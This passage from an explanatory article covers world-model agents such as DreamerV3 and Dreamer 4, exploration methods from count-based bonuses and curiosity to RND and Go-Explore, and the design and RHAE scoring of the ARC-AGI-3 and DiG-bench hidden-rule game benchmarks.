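6. The program adjusts the actor to make actions with good results more likely, and the critic to make its estimates more accurate.

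An agent could practise the walk from the key to the door thousands of times inside its learned model without pressing a button in the real game. When DreamerV3 plays the real game, its actor chooses actions directly, without searching, whereas MuZero searches before it acts.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks to see which parts of its loss mattered, and found that it depended mostly on reconstructing observations and less on predicting rewards and values. DreamerV3 also beat MuZero on Atari with 200 million frames per game, using far less computing power. However, *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) notes that DreamerV3 learned a separate model for each game. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes ScaleZero, a successor to MuZero that shares one model among many tasks.

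Predicting the whole screen can waste effort on details that don't affect play. If the background of the key-and-door game showed a film, a reconstructing model would be trained to predict the film too. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) reports that MuDreamer, a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, performed about as well as the original on Atari and control tasks, and better when the tasks had natural video in the background. An agent can therefore learn before rewards arrive without reconstructing the screen, by predicting other things, such as its own next representation.

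### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 learned to do it without recordings of human play, from sparse rewards for 12 items along the way. Every trained agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, using one graphics processor for nine days. VPT, an earlier OpenAI system, used recordings of human play and 720 graphics processors, also for nine days.

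DreamerV3 didn't have to discover that diamonds were the goal or which items led to them, because people had built this into the rewards. The team also simplified block breaking, because in the normal game a player has to hold a button down for a long time, which is hard for an agent that chooses a new action at every step.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft using only 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, so the agent never played the real game during training. A world model first learned to predict the video. The agent then learned to imitate useful parts of the recordings and to predict rewards, and finally practised inside the model.

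In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent that was built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. These results aren't directly comparable with DreamerV3's, which were based on whether an agent ever found a diamond during training. Dreamer 4 also had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

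People gave Dreamer 4 more help with the goal. They labelled 20 tasks in the recordings, and during the test a fixed series of prompts led the agent from one task to the next. The recordings also showed people who already knew how to play.

In the experiments with missing action labels, the model learned most of how the world behaves from unlabelled video and needed relatively little labelled play to learn what the buttons do. When it was trained on all the video but had actions for only 100 hours of it, it got 85% of the improvement in image accuracy that a full set of actions brought. In another test, it had actions only for Minecraft's ordinary world, and it got 76% of the improvement in two other dimensions of the game, which appeared only in unlabelled video.

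Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the model. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After a player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that nobody had built often appeared. Oasis had learned that blocks tend to appear in groups without learning that each one requires an action.

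Dreamer 4's model sometimes changes the items in the player's inventory for no reason, and it takes into account only the last 9.6 seconds. If a player picked up a key and the screen didn't show that they had it, the model would have no way to predict ten seconds later whether the door should open.

### Where learned models still fail

Small mistakes add up when a model makes predictions from its own predictions. If each step had an independent 1% chance of an error, 85% of 16-step sequences would be free of errors, but only 37% of 100-step sequences would be. A changing policy makes this worse because, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains, a fixed model fails most often in situations that the agent reaches only after its policy has changed. The robotics system World-VLA-Loop therefore keeps adding the new policy's experience to the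 model's training data.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, measured how much agents depend on such corrections. They trained five agents in the usual way, alternating between real play and model training. Then they froze each agent's model and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. The table gives both policies' scores in the real game, which range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best).

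| Agent | Usual training | New policy trained inside the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the models' versions of Pong, the ball sometimes vanished or turned round in mid-air, or a paddle disappeared. In STORM's model, the paddle failed to respond to the controls. The researchers extended the test to 26 Atari games for all the agents except DIAMOND. Depending on the agent, the new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of the games. The researchers trained only one copy of each agent, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent.

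Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can help an agent by producing variations on its recent experience, as long as real play keeps correcting the model. To test this, they stopped updating the models partway through training while the agents continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus didn't, so the explanation accounts for only part of the gap.

Another possible cause is that important objects can be tiny. The ball in Pong covers very few pixels, so a model that loses it may still reproduce almost the whole screen. When the researchers gave extra weight to errors around the ball, policies trained on the models' images improved for four of the five agents. DIAMOND's score rose from −9.6 to −1.0. This fix requires a person to know that the ball matters, and it can't easily help with a rule that isn't tied to any part of the screen.

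Rare events cause a similar problem. An agent that presses buttons at random in the key-and-door game gets a reward about once in 39 presses. A model that always predicts a reward of 0 would be right about the other 38 presses, but the agent couldn't use it to find the way out.

More searching doesn't repair a faulty model. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of action sequences that several planners considered in simulated control tasks. In one block-moving task, a planner succeeded 74% of the time with 13% of its usual search and 71% with all of it. The amount needed ranged from 3% to 80% of the usual search, depending on the model and task.

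A more promising approach is to plan in larger steps, so that fewer predictions depend on one another. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one model to propose reachable intermediate situations and another to find the actions that lead from each to the next. On navigation and object-handling tasks, the system did 135% better than planning with a single-level model. Another layered model, H-JEPA, which AMI Labs released in October 2026, raised planning success in simulated mazes from 18% to 73%, according to *世界模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报.

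Longer plans and better predictions do not help an agent that has never seen the events it needs to plan for. For example, after training on 20 billion frames of each game, MuZero averaged 0 points in the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and 0.4 in Venture.

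## Exploring when the score does not change

Most agents press buttons at random until they first get a reward. In the key-and-door game, this has a 1 in 243 chance of finding the shortest solution in the first five presses. Crossing a corridor of n cells takes at least n presses, and the chance of doing it in the first n is 1 in 3ⁿ.

The game is easier than these odds suggest, because a random player can also win by a longer route. A wrong press only wastes time, so the average number of presses grows roughly with the square of the corridor's length. In many other games, mistakes do more harm. The last column of the table describes a version in which any press that strays from the shortest solution sends the player back to the start.

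| Cells | Chance of the shortest solution at the first attempt | Average random presses to win | Average if every wrong press restarts the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 243 | 39 | 363 |
| 10 | 1 in 59,049 | 159 | 88,572 |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 624 | 5.2 billion |

Montezuma's Revenge is closer to the last column. The player searches rooms full of traps for keys and treasure, and the first level alone has 24 rooms. Getting the first key takes about 70 decisions, according to Lintunen and Machado, and many mistakes are fatal. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that UCT, a classical planning method that uses tree search, also fails, scoring 0 because the game has too many states to search.

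### Bonuses for rare situations

One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself and adds to the game's reward. The simplest kind depends on how often the agent has tried action a in state s:

bonus = β / √N(s, a),

where N is the number of tries and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 0.1, the first try earns 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01. As the bonus fades, the game's own reward takes over. The agent learns values for bonuses just as it does for points, so it can learn to walk several steps to reach a button it has rarely tried.

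Even a crude use of counts helps. Suppose a player always presses the button it has tried least in the current state, and breaks ties in the unlucky order C, B, A. It wins the original game in 17 presses and the 20-cell version in 92, while random play needs an average of 624.

In Atari games, the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. Their program trains a model that gives each screen a probability ρ. After the model has trained on that screen once more, the probability rises to ρ′. The estimated count, or pseudo-count, is

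N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Seeing a familiar screen again barely changes its probability, so its pseudo-count is high. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice. The researchers used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.04 for the screen in this example. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent learned to pass through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

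### Curiosity without a score

Another kind of intrinsic reward measures how badly the agent predicts what happens next. A network first reduces each screen to a list of numbers, φ(x). A second network predicts the numbers for the next screen from the current screen and the action. The intrinsic reward is the squared error,

‖prediction − φ(x′)‖².

The second network then trains on what happened, so the same event produces a smaller reward next time. In the key-and-door game, an agent gets a large reward when the yellow square first disappears and almost none once it can predict the disappearance. Researchers call this reward "curiosity".

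In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents got neither the score nor a signal that the game was over, since that signal can reveal part of the goal.

Curious agents still outscored random players in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the first network encoded the screen. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies became so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

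These results reflect the design of the games as much as the agent's curiosity. Game designers usually put new scenery, enemies and abilities behind the obstacles they want players to overcome. Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty therefore often leads to points. In Breakout, each broken brick gives a point and leaves a less familiar pattern on the screen. Losing all lives brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict, so the agent has a reason to keep the ball in play.

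Curiosity can make an agent play worse when novelty has little to do with points. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, some curious agents scored lower than random players. If the key-and-door game had a long side passage with a different picture on every wall, a curious agent would have a reason to explore it before going through the door. Curious agents beat random play in most games, which is a weak standard, but they did so without any information about the goal.

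### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used prediction error without predicting the future. Their method, RND, works like this:

1. The program creates a target network with random weights and never changes them. The network turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same screen and tries to produce the same numbers.
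3. The squared difference between the two lists is the agent's intrinsic reward.
4. The predictor trains on the screens that the agent visits, so its error falls on those screens and others like them.

The target's numbers don't need to mean anything. The predictor has been trained on familiar screens but not on new ones, so a large error suggests that a screen is new.

The agent estimates future points and future novelty separately. Its estimate of points stops at the end of the current game, but its estimate of novelty includes later games. If the novelty estimate also stopped there, an agent about to try a dangerous jump to an unseen room would treat death as the loss of all future discoveries. Points don't carry over because the agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

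RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for the average person and 2,497 for a similar agent without the bonus. The standard run used 128 copies of the game and 1.97 billion frames. Even when agents weren't rewarded for points, they regularly found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. Once agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, probably because such dangerous moments were rare in their past play.

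The agents seldom finished the first level. It has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door and then disappears. The last room is behind two doors, so a player has to save two keys and give up the immediate points from opening easier doors. Burda and colleagues found that the RND bonus gave agents too little incentive to save the keys, and concluded that RND handles short-term choices but not coordinated decisions over a long time.

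### The noisy television

A prediction can fail because the agent lacks experience or because the outcome is random. More experience doesn't remove the second kind of error. The usual example is a television showing static. An agent that earns rewards for failed predictions can keep earning rewards forever by watching it.

Suppose button C in the key-and-door game now turns a sixth square one of four colours at random. Even the best prediction of its colour is wrong three times out of four, so pressing C keeps earning curiosity rewards. Fetching the key soon stops earning them because its result is always the same.

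Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and a button that changed its channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

Something similar happened without a television in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a fixed series of moves, researchers often use "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. An agent at the edge of a room then can't predict whether one more step will take it into the next room. Burda and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen kept moving between two rooms and averaged only 400 points.

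RND avoids this case because it compares two networks' outputs for a screen the agent has already reached, and the target network's output for any given screen is fixed. But static can produce a different picture every time, and the predictor may never learn to match the target's output for all of them. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) note in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that RND can still treat random observations as new for a long time.

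Another fix is to make the agent ignore things it doesn't control. A network learns to infer which action the agent took by comparing the screens before and after it. This encourages the network to represent the player's position and leave out passing traffic or a timer. Wayfarer, the skill-learning agent of Lintunen and Machado, uses this method. The method doesn't solve the problem when the agent has the remote control, because the picture on the television then depends on its action. In the maze experiment, the television slowed agents with this kind of network too.

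A third approach rewards learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error after a new observation:

progress = eₙ − eₙ₊₁.

In the example, the error for button C's random colour settles at 75%, so the button's reward falls to zero. The agent gets a reward for learning what happens to the key, but only until it can predict the result. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a shift from what surprises the agent to "what the agent is coming to understand".

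Learning progress is harder to measure than prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduces a method that trains a second model to track how the prediction error changes. The method began to advance in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes measuring changes in the network's own weights, and points out that researchers still haven't settled what should count as learning progress.

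### Go-Explore

Bonuses can also disappear before an agent has finished exploring. Suppose two passages lead out of a room. The agent explores the beginning of the left passage, then switches to the right one. It has already used up the bonuses at the entrance to the left passage, so when it finishes the right one, nothing leads it back to the unexplored part. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, call this detachment.

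In a related problem, called derailment, an agent that explores by adding random actions may never get back to a promising place because those actions also disrupt its journey there. If 10% of its steps are random and each random step is fatal, it survives a 70-step path about once in 1,600 attempts.

Go-Explore separates the journey from the exploration:

1. The program shrinks each screen to a small grey image. Screens that look alike at this size share one entry in an archive, along with a route to that point.
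2. It chooses an entry, favouring those it has rarely chosen.
3. It loads a saved copy of the game at that point.
4. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the player tends to keep moving in one direction.
5. It adds any new situations to the archive. If it has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to a known one, it replaces the old route.

The corridor shows how much memory helps. In the 20-cell version where a wrong press restarts the level, random play needs 5.2 billion presses on average. A player that remembers the route to each new state and tries every button there once needs at most 440 presses. If it can load a saved game after a mistake, it needs at most 60.

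This search produces a recorded route, which may fail if anything in the game changes. A second phase therefore trains a network to play under sticky actions. Training starts near the end of a recorded route and moves the starting point backwards as the network improves. The network averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous record.

Another version scored 1,731,645, more than the human world record of 1.2 million. People had written small programs for it that identified the current level and the player's room, position and keys, so that its archive separated the situations that mattered. The 43,791-point agent had no such help interpreting its observations.

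Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that couldn't load saved games and had to learn to walk back to each place. Given the same information about rooms and keys, it averaged 97,728 points, so loading saved games is useful but not essential.

### Montezuma's Revenge in 2026

GowU, a system from Mhammedi and Cohan, combines saved games with RND. Many copies of a game take short random walks in parallel. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the best surviving copy. The best copy is the one with the most points, and ties go to the copy whose screen has the largest RND error. At regular intervals, a whole group of copies moves to its best position. GowU doesn't train a policy during this search. Exploration failed without the RND tie-breaker.

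The search averaged 98,249 points within 400 million frames per run. Networks trained on the recorded routes then averaged 196,312. In Pitfall, GowU averaged 101,972, while Go-Explore had reached 6,954 without extra information about the game.

| Agent | Average score | Loads saved games while exploring | Gets room, position and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | No | No |
| RND | 8,152 | No | No |
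| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore, extra information | 1,731,645 | Yes | Yes |
| Go-Explore, walks back | 97,728 | No | Yes |
| Wayfarer | 4,187 | No | No |
| GowU | 196,312 | Yes | No |
| Average person | 4,753 | No | No |

Wayfarer scored much lower than the others, but it learned from a single copy of the game in 200 million frames, about a tenth of RND's total. Under similar limits, Rainbow averaged 40. Wayfarer rewards its skills for reaching parts of the game that are hard to reach from the current one, so it needs only a handful of decisions to fetch the first key. In the detective game Private Eye, one skill learned to reach a gun that takes about 600 correct single actions to get. Wayfarer's average score in Pitfall was still not above zero.

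Other recent systems improve how Go-Explore chooses where to return. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds a bonus for places next to an area that the agent has surrounded but not entered. With this bonus, the agent found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, up from 152. The bonus did not change the score in Montezuma's Revenge, where such areas are rare. Carlson also describes Intelligent Go-Explore (2025), in which a large pretrained model chooses the place to return to, the actions to try there and the discoveries to keep. The model replaces hand-written rules for these choices, but every decision requires a call to it.

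### Choosing a press as an experiment

All these methods send the agent towards things it has rarely seen or can't yet predict. An agent with specific hypotheses about the rules can do better by choosing an action for which those hypotheses predict different results.

The usual measure is information gain. If the agent gives each hypothesis i a probability pᵢ, its uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

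The expected information gain of an action is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the agent sees the result.

Suppose the newcomer to the original key-and-door game is in cell 3 without the key and has just failed to enter the red square. The red square may be a wall or a door that opens once the yellow square is gone. If both are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit.

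| Next presses | If red is a wall | If red is a locked door | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | No change | No change | 0 bits |
| B | No change | No change | 0 bits |
| A | Blue moves left | Blue moves left | 0 bits |
| A three times, then B four times | Blue stops in cell 3 | Level ends | 1 bit |

No single press distinguishes between the hypotheses, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer one button over another. To test the hypotheses, an agent has to plan the whole seven-press experiment.

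If the newcomer thinks a wall is more likely, with a probability of 0.8, the same experiment has an expected gain of

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits.

The newcomer already has a good guess and so learns less on average. But if red turns out to be a door, the observation provides 2.32 bits.

Partial evidence is also useful. Suppose it is equally likely that red is a wall or that it is a door that opens at random on one press in four. The probability that pressing B again opens the door is then 0.125, and if it opens, the question is settled. If nothing happens, the probability that red is a wall rises only from 0.50 to 0.57. The expected information gain from the press, averaged over both outcomes, is 0.14 bits.

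Using information gain also avoids the noisy television problem. If both hypotheses predict the same random colours when the player presses C, seeing another colour doesn't favour either of them, so the gain is zero.

However, the agent needs a list of hypotheses, which a newcomer to the game lacks. Bellemare and colleagues add that information gain is often impractical to compute for complex models. They prove that, for a broad class of models, it is at most 1/N̂, which links it to the simpler count-based bonuses. Agents that write their hypotheses as code can compare predictions another way.

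### StochasticGoose

In the summer of 2025, teams entered agents in a contest on a preview of ARC-AGI-3. The agents had to complete as many levels as possible in three games they hadn't seen. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs came first with 18 levels and a score of 12.58%. The score also takes into account how many actions people needed.

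StochasticGoose didn't wait for a completed level to learn from. It trained on whether each action changed the picture. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes the procedure:

1. The agent stores each frame with the action it took and a label for whether the next frame was different. It keeps up to 200,000 different pairs of frames and actions.
2. An image-processing network learns to predict the probability of a change for each of five buttons and for a click on each of the 4,096 positions in the grid.
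3. The agent draws a type of action at random, favouring those likely to change the frame. If it draws a click, it chooses the position in the same way.
4. On reaching a new level, it deletes its stored experience and resets the network.

This signal rules out useless actions but doesn't show which of the others leads to the goal. In the key-and-door game, the agent would soon learn to avoid C. A player that chose randomly but never made a press that did nothing would win in 21 presses on average, compared with 39 for ordinary random play. The reduction is much larger when most of 4,096 possible clicks do nothing.

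The agent would learn that B has no effect at the red square while the player lacks the key. Once the player has the key, the screen differs by only one square, so the network might wrongly predict that B still does nothing. Drawing actions at random gives the agent a chance to try B anyway. If a game showed a counter that changed every turn, every action would change the frame and the labels would be useless.

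ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks without any result in the game vc33 before it learned where clicking worked. It used 255,964 actions in the contest, or about 14,000 for each level it completed, and finished only two games. Resetting the network also meant that it had to rediscover what was clickable on each new level.

The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, kept a map of the frames it had visited and avoided actions that led in circles or changed nothing. It completed 13 levels and scored 6.71%. Fluxonian, which used a language model, completed 5 levels but scored 8.04% because it needed far fewer actions. ARC Prize concluded that random search could solve some preview games too easily.

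The full benchmark penalises extra actions, but its public games have a similar weakness. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) classifies all 25 as reachable without intelligent exploration, so good results on these games don't show that an agent explores well. Tufa Labs' 2026 entry, which ARC Prize calls a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose, uses a language model that writes and runs its own code.

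## Measuring whether an agent has found the rules

ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the program replays the recorded actions of human players. It hasn't discovered the games' rules, and it would fail if someone changed a level.

A high score can mean just as little when an agent chooses its own actions, for instance because it may already know the game. A language model that has read a solution to the key-and-door game can win in five presses without experimenting. ARC Prize saw signs of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier set of puzzles. The puzzles represented colours as numbers, without a key in the prompt, but the model's reasoning used the right colours.

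New games can also resemble those an agent has practised on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and that the model's gains were smaller on a private set of puzzle games. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the benchmark's own games.

Long training can hide a lack of understanding too, as it did in the Atari agents that failed when researchers made their games easier. A player may also win by luck, for example by opening the door in the key-and-door game without learning that it can be locked.

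### What an ARC-AGI-3 game looks like

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to rule out these explanations by using new games, keeping most of them secret and scoring only an agent's first encounter with each. The agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of such grids when something moves. It can act through five buttons, an undo button and clicks on a cell, though many games use only some of these. Nothing happens between actions, so quick reflexes don't help.

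Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In a version of the key-and-door game, level 2 could add a second key, level 3 could add a door that closes again, and level 4 could have both. ARC Prize's designers avoid games that have a single mechanic and only get larger.

The designers assume that players understand objects, simple geometry and basic physics such as gravity, and that they can recognise when something pursues a goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things like keys, and don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go".

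ARC Prize checks that two games are different enough by comparing programs that solve them. If one program can solve both games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models, which involves a small risk of leaks, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less.

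### Making lucky wins unlikely

Before a game reaches human testers, ARC Prize's software plays it at random. In one test, random play must not win any level in up to 50,000 actions. In a longer test of 1,000,000 actions, it may win only the first level.

The software also draws a map of each level, with points for game states and arrows for actions. When two routes lead to the same state, the software merges them, which keeps the map small enough to calculate or estimate the chance of winning by random play. That chance must be no higher than 1 in 10,000. The key-and-door game would fail because a random player has a 1 in 243 chance of winning in the first five presses alone. The first level of the public game ls20 is also over the limit, at 1 in 355, but ARC Prize accepts occasional lucky wins on introductory levels.

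*Explore Before You Solve* appears to contradict this screening. It reports that a single action wins 10 of the 25 public games and that repeating one action 50 to 200 times wins another 8. These are unlikely to be complete wins, since every game has at least six levels. The paper also reports a bug in 18 games, where a click without coordinates causes an error that the game library returns as a win. In the paper's test, random play with 200 actions per game won no games.

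### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game. Each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes, with no instructions. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two people completed every level. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

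ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person completes them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the public games, and players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

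momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that ARC Prize designed its measurements to guarantee a high human score. Removing games that people can't solve is reasonable, because it shows that the remaining ones are possible. But it makes the comparison between 100% and 0.26% misleading. The AI figure is an average score, whereas the human figure draws on different successful players for different games.

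### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores agents by Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, pronounced "ray". The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people did.

If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a actions, the formula in *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level a score of

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

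Suppose five people complete the key-and-door game in 5, 6, 7, 9 and 11 presses. The baseline is 7. An agent that takes 14 presses has an efficiency of 7/14, or 0.5, and gets 0.5² = 25% of the credit. Without squaring, it would get 50%, which ARC Prize considers too generous for such an inefficient solution.

A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. If the agent completes the first k of n levels, the score is

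E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so the first level is worth 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that completes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score T is the average over all games:

T = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) / N,

where N is the number of games.

Scoring each level separately prevents long levels from dominating the total score. In the game vc33, level 6 takes people about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If ARC Prize added up the actions across levels, a small inefficiency on level 6 would outweigh everything the player did on level 1.

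Only actions that reach the game count, so an agent can reason or run code for any length of time. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent on its official leaderboard once it has used five times the human baseline number of actions for a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a win after that many actions would earn at most 4% of the level's credit. But stopping an agent also prevents it from reaching later levels, which are worth more.

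### Two versions of the 1.15 cap

The benchmark's documents give two different maximum scores for a level. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the efficiency at 1.15 and then squares it, so the maximum is 1.3225, or 132%. The report's text gives a range from 0% to 115%. ARC Prize's scoring guide also gives a maximum of 1.15, which would mean squaring the efficiency first and then capping it. The table shows both versions for a baseline of 7 presses.

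| Presses | Efficiency | Level score by the formula | Level score by the prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.40 | 132% | 115% |
| 6 | 1.17 | 132% | 115% |
| 7 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 40% | 40% |
| 14 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 35 | 0.20 | 4% | 4% |

The difference matters when an agent plays some levels very well and others badly. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 7, and an agent takes 6 actions on each of the first four and 14 on the last. The formula gives a score of (10 × 1.3225 + 5 × 0.25)/15 = 96.5%, while the prose gives (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25)/15 = 85%. Researchers have copied both versions. *Explore Before You Solve* squares the cap, and also gives 132% to each game it counts as solved, although a whole game can't score more than 100%.

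According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline at the benchmark's launch was the second-best player and the level cap was 100%. ARC Prize changed both on April 14. It had found a level where an early choice, made without enough information, could prevent a player from matching the best action counts. It had also seen people beat the baseline on almost every level but score less than 100% because of one poor level. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

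The lucky player who wins the key-and-door game in five presses still gets the maximum score. The newcomer who took eleven presses gets 40%, despite having seen that the door blocks a player without the key. A score on one level therefore doesn't distinguish luck from understanding, but scores on a series of levels can if the later ones require a rule that the lucky player missed.

### DiG-bench

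Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues released *DiG-bench*, a benchmark of 70 text games with hidden rules and goals, in August 2026. Each observation is a short string, usually on one line. For example, the key-and-door game could appear as `o@..#`, where `@` is the player.

Human designers made each game from scratch. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player must reach the goals. Games have between 1 and 16 levels, and most have fewer than ten possible actions. A player who runs out of steps on a level loses a life. The researchers published 21 games and keep the other 49 private.

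Many games also have a "creative mode", where players can experiment without using up steps or lives. It usually starts from a different position, so players can't work out a solution there and copy it.

One game shows why this helps. The player has learned to build a bridge by activating an object, but on level 3 the bridge is too short to cross a barrier. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on a `~` makes the bridge three times as long. Back in the real level, the player can no longer win, so they wait for the steps to run out, restart, carry the `~` to the barrier and cross. DiG-bench doesn't deduct anything for the experiment or the waiting, as long as the player stays within the limits.

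### What happens when a model is told the rules

A game with hidden rules may also be difficult for other reasons, such as the player forgetting what happened earlier or being unable to plan a long series of moves. To test this, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's dynamics and win condition, but no advice on how to play.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Games won out of 70 |
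|---|---|
| Without the rules | 18 |
| With the rules | 69 |

With the rules, the model still lost one game, but it completed seven of that game's eight levels, compared with two without the rules. It also almost stopped using creative mode once it knew the rules.

This is strong evidence that finding the rules was the main obstacle for this model. It could already plan and act well enough to win 51 more games. The comparison covered only this model, so a weaker one might also fail for other reasons.

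### Results by model and tier

The games fall into seven tiers by difficulty for AI, from 1 (easiest) to 7 (hardest). Opus 5 did best overall, with 50 wins out of 70, while the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B won one game. Taking the best model's result on each game, the models together scored 57 out of 70, but only 9 out of 20 in the two hardest tiers. These results come from a basic harness that shows the model the game and passes on its chosen action.

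Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, summarises the results by tier:

| Tier | Models with wins |
|---|---|
| 4 | GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won some games |
| 6 | Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 won some games |
| 7 | Only Opus 5 and Fable 5 won any, at a rate of 0.2 |

More elaborate harnesses didn't help where a direct comparison was possible. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with tools for running code than in the basic harness. Opus 5 also did no better in Prime Agent, a harness that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a high score on one set of hidden-rule games evidently doesn't guarantee success on another.

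Most models played each game only once, so nobody knows how much their results would vary from run to run. The top two tiers have only 20 games in total, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the ranking there. The large gap between Opus 5 and Qwen is much harder to attribute to chance. Games cut off by cost or time limits also counted as losses. Fable 5, which played only the top two tiers, had five runs end this way. The tests ended on August 11, 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

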